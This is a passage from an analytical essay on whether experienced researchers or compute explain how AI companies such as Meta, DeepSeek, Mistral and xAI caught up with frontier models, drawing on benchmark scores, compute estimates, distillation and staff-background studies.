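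The founders' comments are more informative about what they lacked. In *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, Dina (2026) quotes the company as saying that the deal would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year, because its research was now worth scaling. Levy wrote that deep learning happens when a small, talented team "operates a big computer". SSI had had the team for two years, and its founders evidently thought it also needed more compute.

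### The five companies compared

Times to a first model in the table are measured from the company's founding to its first release or announcement. The models were not equally hard to build, since Inkling took several times more compute than Mistral 7B and frontier models had improved a lot in between.

| Company | Where its founding researchers came from | Compute | Time to first model | First model against the frontier | Standing in 2026 |
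|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI, including leaders of the GPT-3 work | Rented with part of more than $7 billion raised or promised by early 2024 | About 2 years | Behind GPT-4, released the same day; level with it a year later | At the frontier in November |
| Mistral | DeepMind and Meta | About 500 GPUs at first; 3,000 for Mistral Large 3 | 4 months | Far behind GPT-4, but ahead of Llama 2 at nearly twice its size | Well behind, with an index score of 26 in November |
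| xAI | DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | 100,000 GPUs in 2024, then more | 8 months | Behind GPT-4; at the frontier 15 months later | Close to the leaders on one web application ranking in July |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | Undisclosed; due to grow tenfold by mid-2027 | None after 29 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mostly OpenAI | About 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain Inkling; a gigawatt due from 2027 | 17 months | Behind the leaders, by its own account | Behind, with an index score of 31 in November |

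Experienced people with a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs seem able to produce a competent model in less than a year, if they aim low enough. Reaching the frontier took Anthropic three years and xAI nearly two, and both spent billions of dollars. The order in which the companies got there has more to do with their compute than with how distinguished their founders were. But five cases are too few to measure either effect, and every company in the table had experienced staff, so we can't tell what the same money would have bought without them.

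### Why these cases are a biased sample

Two of the five companies reached the frontier, but that isn't the success rate for spinouts in general. All five are on the list because they are famous, and they are famous partly because investors expected them to succeed.

Investors fund the best-known leavers first. They valued SSI at $5 billion three months after it opened, when they had little to judge except Sutskever's record, and Murati raised $2 billion before releasing anything. An equally capable researcher unknown outside the laboratory could not have raised the money to buy nearly as many chips. A list of famous spinouts will therefore exaggerate the power of know-how.

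The founders were also exceptional before they left. Amodei and Sutskever had run research at OpenAI, and an average member of staff would be unlikely to get the same results. They chose when to leave and whom to take. People usually start a company only when they believe there is an opening in the market, as Mensch did when he saw developers' interest in Meta's small model.

Discussions of spinouts leave out the less successful ones. Adept started in 2022 with two inventors of the transformer and a former vice-president of OpenAI, and raised more than $400 million. Amazon hired most of its founders in 2024. Inflection, whose founders included a co-founder of DeepMind, raised about $1.5 billion before Microsoft hired most of its staff the same year. Both companies were large enough for the press to notice when they gave up. Nobody has a good count of the groups that left a leading laboratory,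 failed to raise enough money and took other jobs.

There is also some bias in the other direction, because a company can have plenty of know-how and still be far from the frontier if it is trying to do something else. SSI refused to release intermediate products, Thinking Machines concentrated on models that customers can adapt, and Mistral began with small models. Counting these companies as failed attempts to reach the frontier would understate what their founders could have done with the same resources and a different aim.

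If a government closed a leading AI company, several of its researchers might be famous enough to raise billions. Most of the others, including the many who never wanted to start a business, would probably join a company that already had the chips, as Zoph and Tulloch eventually did.

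## Hiring into companies that already had the compute

Researchers who join a large company don't have to raise money for chips first. Meta and Tencent had data, money and large engineering staffs before they hired anyone senior from OpenAI, and Meta also had some of the world's biggest data centres. Both had also trained their own models, which can be compared with later ones. If such a company improves soon after the new researchers arrive, they are more likely to be the cause than at a spinout, which acquires its researchers and chips at about the same time. But the new researchers are rarely the only change, because companies that hire on this scale tend to reorganise and spend more at the same time.

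### Meta's position in the spring of 2025

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics widely panned it. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that the company later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise some of its published test scores. A lack of chips doesn't explain the failure well, since Meta had far more than Mistral or any other young company. Compute seemed to matter more than the founders' experience in the histories of the spinouts, but Llama 4 shows that compute alone isn't enough.

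Meta's earlier staff had done better than Llama 4. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, came close to the best closed models of the time, even though several of the people behind the first LLaMA had already left for Mistral. Llama 4 is therefore an unusually low baseline, and Meta's next model would probably have been better even if the company had hired nobody.

### The hiring and the rebuilt stack

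In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang had never run research at a frontier laboratory, but many of the people hired that summer had worked at one. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named eleven recruits in a memo to staff, and seven of them had worked at OpenAI. They included Shengjia Zhao, whom eWeek's *'Avocado' Marks Meta's Pivot From Open Source* calls a co-creator of ChatGPT, and Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models. Some pay packages reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

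Bansal had experience with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Meta had an obvious gap there, since Llama 4 answered immediately. OpenAI had released the first well-known reasoning model in September 2024, and other developers had published training methods by the summer of 2025. Meta could have learned a good deal from those papers, but people who had already trained such models would know which of the published details mattered.

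The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) explains that the company had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining software and methods, with changes to the model's architecture, optimisation and choice of data. According to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026), Meta had delayed the model earlier in the year because it did worse than rival models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing.

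Artificial Analysis, which had early access from Meta but ran its own tests, ranked Muse Spark fourth in the world. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the model a score of 52, compared with 18 at release for Maverick, the stronger of the two Llama 4 models. Part of the difference is that Muse Spark is a reasoning model and Maverick is not. Muse Spark also scored 154 on Epoch AI's index, where the top score that week was 158, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index*.

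Muse Spark ranked second among the models Artificial Analysis had tested on understanding images, but it trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at practical office work. It led a difficult medical test with 42.8 per cent, against 40.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 14.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the training data for health questions, so that lead probably came more from money and data than from knowledge the recruits brought with them.

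Still, Meta's new unit took only about ten months from its founding to rank fourth, while xAI, the quickest of the spinouts, needed almost two years to reach the frontier. This fits the studies of star analysts, whose performance fell little when they moved to a stronger firm or brought colleagues along. But the recruits also joined thousands of engineers who already knew how to run Meta's data centres, an advantage none of the spinouts had.

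### Later versions

Meta released improved models quickly. Artificial Analysis changed its index several times in 2026, so scores from different months aren't comparable, but the gap between Meta and the leader in each month roughly shows Meta's position. The July, August and September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and the October figures come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

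| Month in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 | 5 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2 |

By mid-October Meta seemed almost level with the leader. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its index, so that tests with private questions or hidden answers made up 60 per cent of it. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places on the revised index, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50, so Muse Wonder Full must have been at least eight points behind the leader. It still came first on one of the nine tests. The standard version of Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*,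 2026).

Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, and Llama 4 gives reason to suspect Meta of this. But the new tests also seem to separate models more in general. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 at the same time. Meta seems to have been close to the frontier since April 2026, though probably further from it than the scores in the table suggest.

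The later models are also weaker evidence of what the hired researchers contributed, because Meta's compute kept growing. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes training the October models at Prometheus, a data centre of about one gigawatt, and attributes their better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models (the models that pretraining produces, before post-training). Muse Spark was small by design, so its ranking in April owed less to scale.

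### The tenfold saving in compute

Meta's most relevant claim for measuring know-how is that its new methods would let it match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". To estimate this, the company trained a series of small models with those methods, fitted a scaling law to the results and calculated how many FLOP it would need to reach a given level of performance.

This doesn't mean that Muse Spark itself used a tenth of Maverick's compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the downloadable version 42 billion active parameters, compared with Maverick's 17 billion. If the April model was the same size, it could have used a tenth of the compute only by training on fewer than a trillion tokens, compared with about 22 trillion for Maverick. The Next Web also credited the saving to "thought compression",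 which trains a model to reason in fewer words, but Meta's own post attributes it to better pretraining.

Other developers improved over the same period, and Meta could have adopted many of their methods without hiring anyone. Efficiency gains multiply, so dividing the tenfold saving by the industry's progress gives the part that is particular to Meta:

gain particular to Meta = 10 ÷ *g*ᵗ

Here *g* is the industry's efficiency gain per year and *t* is the number of years between the two sets of methods. The two models came out a year apart, so *t* is about 1. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* gives a doubling time of 6 to 12 months for efficiency, which makes *g* between 2 and 4. Epoch AI's later analysis of test scores puts *g* at about 6.

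| Industry's gain per year | Gain particular to Meta | Share of the tenfold gain the industry explains |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5-fold | 30% |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 60% |
| 6-fold | 1.7-fold | 78% |

The shares are logarithmic, so a threefold gain would count as about half of a tenfold one. On these assumptions, ordinary progress explains somewhere between a third and four-fifths of the saving. It could explain all of it if Llama 4 was already out of date when it was released. If Maverick's methods were six months behind the industry's, *t* would be 1.5, and at sixfold progress a year an average developer would have gained nearly fifteenfold. That is more than the tenfold Meta reported, though Meta said "over" tenfold, so its true figure may be somewhat higher.

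The remainder after the division doesn't measure what the recruits contributed, either. Some of the industry's progress was unpublished, and Meta may have learned about it only by hiring people from OpenAI and Google. On the other hand, Meta's existing staff could have produced some of the gain specific to the company. The calculation mainly shows that a tenfold saving over a year is less remarkable than it sounds.

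It is also unclear whether the result holds at full size. Results from small models have misled experienced researchers before, and Meta has published no test of the comparison on a pair of large models. *Life After Llama* points out that Meta also did not disclose the model's architecture, training data or training methods. Muse Wonder's strong results suggest that the new methods work at larger scale, but they don't confirm the size of the saving.

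### What else changed at Meta

Meta's capital spending, most of it on data centres and chips, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025. So although Meta had the compute before the recruits arrived, it had a good deal more by the time Muse Spark came out. The Next Web gives a forecast of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, but most of that would have come too late for Muse Spark's April release.

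The Scale AI deal brought in a chief executive whose business was training data, along with several of his engineers. Better data is one of the three pretraining improvements Meta listed, so part of the saving may have come from Scale's expertise rather than from the recruits who had trained frontier models. In March 2026 Meta also set up an applied AI unit to improve its training data. Weiss (2026) writes in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that the unit drew in engineers and developers for data collection work that some found mind-numbing.

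Zuckerberg also became personally involved in day-to-day work on the new models, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025). A chief executive who is this involved can settle arguments over chips and priorities that would otherwise take months, and Meta seems to have had many arguments. Current and former employees told Ars Technica about early research difficulties and internal politics for *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026). The reorganisation may therefore have slowed the recruits somewhat as well as helping them.

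Meta may also have learned from other companies' models. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the team was using Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen to train Muse Spark, then code-named Avocado. This could mean distillation, or something more modest such as using the models to filter data. All three are open-weight models, so a company could do the same without hiring anyone from the firms that built them. But Muse Spark ranked above all three, so copying them alone is unlikely to explain its performance.

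### Tencent and ByteDance

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, hired far fewer people from OpenAI than Meta did but gave one of them a great deal of authority. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI in September 2025, according to The Standard, and Tencent announced his appointment as chief AI scientist that December. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) reports that he also took charge of two new departments, for AI infrastructure and large language models, and that as chief scientist he reported directly to Tencent's president.

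Yao was known for research on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. He had helped develop ReAct, a method that has a model alternate between reasoning and acting, and had worked on OpenAI's first agent products. Building a frontier model also requires expertise in pretraining and in running data centres. One agent specialist could not have brought what OpenAI's team knew about either, so Yao had to rely on Tencent's existing staff, or on further hires, for most of the work.

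In April 2026, about seven months after Yao left OpenAI, Tencent released a preview of Hy3, the next model in its Hunyuan family. The full version followed in early July. *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* (Zheng, 2026) quotes a senior Tencent executive as saying that Yao had simplified things a lot and that Hunyuan had made great progress, but an employer's praise for its own hire is weak evidence. The same month, Tencent hired Tian Yonglong, who had worked on image models at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to help develop models that handle both pictures and text. He arrived too late to have contributed much to Hy3.

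Independent rankings give little sign that Hy3 moved Tencent ahead of its domestic competitors. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the top six models were all American. The Chinese models it singled out were Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, all made by companies smaller than Tencent. Hunyuan was not among the leaders, but a summary of the leaders doesn't show how much it improved under Yao.

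Tencent is also a worse example than Meta of a company that already had the compute. It had money and an enormous user base, but American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* argues that Chinese laboratories have too little compute to truly reach the frontier. If so, Yao's results at Tencent would understate what he could have achieved at Meta.

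ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025 to lead basic research in its AI group. ByteDance released Doubao 1.6 that June, but a release so soon after Wu's arrival is little evidence of his influence. The company already had a large research group and one of China's most popular chatbots.

### What a cleaner comparison would need

Meta's history suggests that experienced recruits are very valuable to a company that has plenty of compute but uses it badly. With their help, such a company can get close to the frontier in under a year, and the staff of a closed laboratory might do it faster if whole teams moved together. Meta's history doesn't show that a company needs recruits to get there. Meta's earlier staff built Llama 3, and SemiAnalysis suggests that Muse Spark could even count as a relative regression from it.

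A useful comparison would be a company that expanded its compute as fast as Meta did but kept its old research staff. Microsoft had enormous data centres and contractual access to OpenAI's intellectual property, which SemiAnalysis judges it failed to use effectively. But it had little reason to try, because its agreement with OpenAI restricted its own work on the most general AI until late 2025, and it could sell OpenAI's models in the meantime. Its case is therefore weak evidence that files and chips are worth much less without the people.

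Meta could extend its experiment by training another series of small models on its own data, using only methods published by April 2026. Maverick's methods would need more than ten times as much compute as Muse Spark's, and the published methods would fall between them. The gap between the published methods and Muse Spark's would show how much compute the unpublished know-how saved. Meta compared Muse Spark with the leading base models available from other companies and found it significantly more efficient, but those models also differed in their data.

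Even then, Meta would need records of who proposed each change to separate the recruits' ideas from those of existing staff. Ideally, it would also have assigned recruits to some teams several months before others and used the teams still waiting as a comparison, though a company in a hurry to catch up is unlikely to do that.

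## Teams that caught up without staff from the leading laboratories

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a better test than Meta of whether a developer needs experienced recruits, because it had chips but apparently hired nobody from a leading laboratory for its core team. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. According to Fortune, High-Flyer began buying Nvidia GPUs and building computing systems with them in 2019, well ahead of most Chinese firms. It set up DeepSeek as a separate research group in May 2023.

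### Who built the models

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that the staff were mostly new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies and people a few years out of university. He said that everyone who worked on V2, the company's main model at the time, was local, and that none had returned from overseas. KrASIA reports that many recruits had never trained a model and that some had no background in computer science.

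The Korea Times (2025) reports that DeepSeek credits Gao Huazuo and Zeng Wangding with key innovations in multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs while processing text to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount. Gao graduated in physics in 2017, and Zeng started a master's degree in 2021.

Two studies checked the backgrounds of DeepSeek's staff more systematically. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that records where each author worked. They extended the work in a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution.

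| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Never affiliated outside China | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation, past or present | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and ten of them have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The other core members did not necessarily work at a leading laboratory, because an American affiliation usually means a university. In the first study, 49 authors had American links, and their 65 institutions were mostly universities, along with some hospitals and companies. One author had a link to Google, and none to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Of those 49 authors, 31 had spent only a year in the country.

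Zegart and Johnston also name places where core members had studied or worked. Most are universities, and the closest to a frontier laboratory is Microsoft Research, where Guo Daya, one of R1's main contributors, had spent time. These affiliations give no sign that any core member had worked at a leading AI company, although publication records would not show someone who worked at one and published nothing.

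The catalogue also seems to confuse people who share a name. It lists several moves between China and the United States for Liang, while ChinaTalk's translation describes a career spent entirely in China. It also links DeepSeek authors to a cancer hospital and an American charity for infants. Such mistakes probably exaggerate the staff's foreign experience.

DeepSeek's researchers were inexperienced only in a narrow sense. In early 2025 the core team's median citation count was 501, compared with 338 for the people OpenAI listed on its o1 safety report. Some of those citations were to DeepSeek's own papers, but the staff were clearly capable scientists. Those who had studied abroad may have brought home useful general skills, as the first generation of nuclear scientists did in many countries.

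### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. It also showed that the model's results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning before it answered. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training data, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

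DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024 and the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 reasoned about as well as the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. But OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before announcing it, and by the time R1 came out, OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger model that would soon replace o1.

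Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little extra compute to teach it to reason. The R1 figure is easier to check. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining.

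The well-known $6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 covers only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the real cost of compute closer to half a billion dollars. A team without experienced recruits has to learn by experiment, so DeepSeek's failed and preliminary runs may have taught it what such recruits would already have known.

The same rule of thumb gives the pretraining compute for the earlier models.

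| Date of paper | Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Result in DeepSeek's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeek LLM 67B | 8 × 10²³ | Better than Meta's Llama 2 at a similar size |
| May 2024 | V2 | 1 × 10²⁴ | Among the best open-weight models |
| December 2024 | V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Comparable to leading closed models |
| January 2025 | R1 | V3's, plus reasoning training | Comparable to o1 at reasoning |

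DeepSeek based its first model largely on Meta's published LLaMA design, but the published scaling laws disagreed with one another, so the team ran its own experiments to decide how to divide its compute. V2 then cost 42.5 per cent less to train than the first model and performed better. The team later trained V3 without once having to return to an earlier saved copy of the model to recover from a jump in the loss. Keeping a large run stable takes judgement that is supposed to be hard to learn from papers, but DeepSeek's staff seem to have acquired it in under two years.

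They had also developed much of R1's training method before o1 appeared. In February 2024 DeepSeek published an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one, for instance by checking it against the known solution. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of its group:

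advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If one answer in a group of four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Earlier methods usually trained a second large model to predict an answer's score. GRPO saves compute by using the group's average score instead.

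DeepSeek already had a strong base model and a suitable algorithm when OpenAI announced o1. It learned from the announcement that the kind of training used for o1 was worth much more compute, though its staff may already have been heading the same way. Physicists who knew that the helium-neon laser worked had a similar advantage.

Other developers also followed quickly: Alibaba previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, Google did so in December, and the Chinese company Moonshot released one on the same day as R1. Google and Moonshot are less useful cases here, because Google is itself a leading laboratory and Moonshot's founder had worked at Google and Meta. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, an experienced laboratory had a working version several weeks sooner than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek released a finished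 model before Anthropic, whose model came out in February 2025.

DeepSeek's method became much easier to copy once the company published it. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, using about $30 of computing. Training a frontier model is far harder, but the result shows that people could learn most of the basic method without being taught by someone who already knew it.

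### What distillation could have supplied

Distillation is another possible substitute for experienced staff. In its original form, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. For each position in the text, training reduces this quantity:

distillation loss = Σ *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. A competitor rarely has access to all these probabilities, so it uses a cruder version. It sends the teacher many questions, collects the written answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to produce the rest.

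OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs, and repeated the accusation to American legislators a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek and more than 13 million for MiniMax. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

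DeepSeek is unlikely to have got R1's reasoning mainly by copying o1, because OpenAI hid most of that reasoning from users. Anthropic's figures also suggest a limited role for Claude. If each exchange averaged about 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes for MiniMax, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would total about 1.5 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3. But a strong base model can learn a good deal from a small amount of data. DeepSeek showed this by training several smaller open-weight models on about 4 billion tokens of examples prepared with R1. The table, from Epoch AI, compares R1 with four distilled versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

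| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI calculates that distillation made these models several times more efficient in pretraining compute on GPQA and hundreds of times or more on MATH. The two results differ so much that neither is a good guide to general ability. Olmo 3 may be a better one. This open model beat others of its size on a range of tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in that case. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold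 across a broad set of abilities, but probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

Distillation lets a newcomer's model learn from a stronger model what good answers look like, but it doesn't give the newcomer's developers the judgement needed to build a better teacher model. They will probably still need to run reinforcement learning themselves, and the leading companies can withhold their best models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists both export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese developers could end up as much as nine months behind. Since either could widen the gap, a wider gap wouldn't show how much distillation had helped.

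If a government closed a leading company and withdrew its models, teams like DeepSeek could no longer distil from them. They would lose one of their substitutes for experienced staff unless they could distil from another company's models.

### How far behind DeepSeek was in 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The company wrote in its own report, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, estimated the gap at about eight months and found V4 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some whose questions are not public.

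Those tests explain much of the disagreement. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI also combines its tests into one scale, on which every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so its odds were about twelve times V4's.

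刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, reports that by late November the top ten models on the Artificial Analysis index all came from outside China. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked eleventh, 18 points behind the leader. DeepSeek was doing much better on price. One version of its V4.1 Flash handled nearly 40 per cent of the text going through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

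DeepSeek's lag could come from a lack of insiders or a lack of chips, since it was short of both. Meta's Muse Spark, released in the same month as DeepSeek's V4, was closer to the frontier, but Meta had both insiders and chips, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blamed bans on exports of advanced chips in 2024, saying, "Money has never been the problem for us."

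In the same interview, Liang roughly estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. At Epoch AI's sixfold annual rate of progress, this fourfold handicap equals about nine months. Liang was guessing about other companies' private methods, and DeepSeek improved a lot in the following months, but his estimate suggests that the gap in know-how caused a delay of months rather than years.

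### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

An earlier case from biology shows more clearly how much partial information helps. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin at CASP14, a contest for programs that predict the shapes of proteins. DeepMind at first described the system only in outline. Researchers elsewhere knew that it used attention, the central mechanism of transformers, to compare related protein sequences, and that another part of the network turned the result directly into a three-dimensional structure. They did not know the detailed design or how DeepMind had trained it.

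A small academic team led from the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, a system similar to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, in about seven months. The papers on the two systems were published on the same day, 15 July 2021. RoseTTAFold's average accuracy on the CASP14 proteins was 80.3 per cent and AlphaFold 2's was 90.2, where 100 would be a perfect match of overall shape. Epoch AI, which read these scores off a chart, roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and AlphaFold 2 about twice that. Extra compute might have closed some of the gap, though Epoch AI suspects that AlphaFold 2 also used its compute better.

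The Washington team had no DeepMind staff, but its laboratory had worked on protein structures for more than twenty years. It already had software, data and a good sense of which predictions looked wrong. Once DeepMind had shown what was possible, the team had much of what it needed to catch up.

The knowledge needed to match AlphaFold 2 seems to have been largely explicit. After DeepMind published its full paper and the code for running AlphaFold 2, a group led from Columbia University trained its own version, OpenFold, and matched the original's accuracy. DeepMind's staff had surely developed tacit knowledge while building the system, but others could do without most of it once they had a full description. Frontier AI companies no longer publish such complete descriptions.

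### Apertus and Trinity

Apertus, a language model from a Swiss public project, shows what a team can do mainly from published methods. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre launched the wider research initiative in December 2023 and released Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around one and a half times as much as R1's whole training.

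Apertus was much weaker than R1. On general language tests it roughly matched the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was then 14 months old, and it was worse than Llama at mathematics and programming. The Swiss team had access to papers and a similar amount of compute to DeepSeek, but did not match its results. This was partly because the team had different aims. It used only data that it considered lawful to use, covered more than 1,000 languages and did not attempt R1's large-scale reasoning training. Even so, the difference is so large that the literature probably lacked something important.

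Arcee AI, an American start-up with about 30 employees, released Trinity Large in January 2026. The company says it built four models in six months for $20 million, including salaries, and that the largest took 33 days to pretrain on 2,048 GPUs. Trinity Large uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. In Arcee's tests, the base model was comparable to Llama 4 Maverick, which was well behind the frontier when Meta released it nine months earlier.

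Arcee used public knowledge, but it got its training data from DatologyAI, a specialist company whose chief executive had worked at Meta and DeepMind. A new team can therefore get some know-how from a supplier without hiring the people who have it, and a researcher who leaves a large laboratory can spread what they know to many customers at once.

### The know-how DeepSeek grew for itself

Liang thinks tacit knowledge matters, although DeepSeek's success is sometimes taken to mean that it doesn't matter much. When his interviewer asked what would protect DeepSeek if it gave away its inventions, he answered that its value lay in the team, whose members "accumulate know-how" and form an organisation able to innovate. He also said that technology has no secrets, but that copying it takes time and money. A rival could in theory reproduce Nvidia's chips, he said, but it would have to build a team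 from scratch and then catch up with the next generation.

How long DeepSeek took to catch up depends on the starting date. It released R1 20 months after its founding, about as long as xAI took to reach the frontier with experienced recruits. But High-Flyer had been building GPU systems since 2019, and Liang said in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (暗涌Waves, 2023) that many of the fund's original team had worked on AI. Counting from 2019, R1 took more than five years. The right figure is probably in between, because running GPUs for a hedge fund teaches people a lot about hardware but much less about language models.

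More recent evidence comes from a four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026. A transcript began circulating that July, and The Low Down, a business newsletter, published parts of it in English. Liang has not confirmed that the transcript is accurate, but Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended a funding round within days of the leak.

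In the transcript, Liang says that shortages of AI talent last only two or three years because people can be trained quickly. He thinks the main gap with American companies is in high-quality labelled data, meaning examples that skilled people have written or marked. OpenAI and Anthropic started earlier, and DeepSeek could not catch up just by spending more. Half of its core researchers were working on labelling. An experienced recruit might know what good examples look like, but would still need time to produce enough of them.

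Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek consisted of "regular people" whose strength was teamwork, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. That fits the studies in which inventors and doctors did better with partners they had worked with for years. But an employer also has a reason to say this when competitors are trying to hire its staff.

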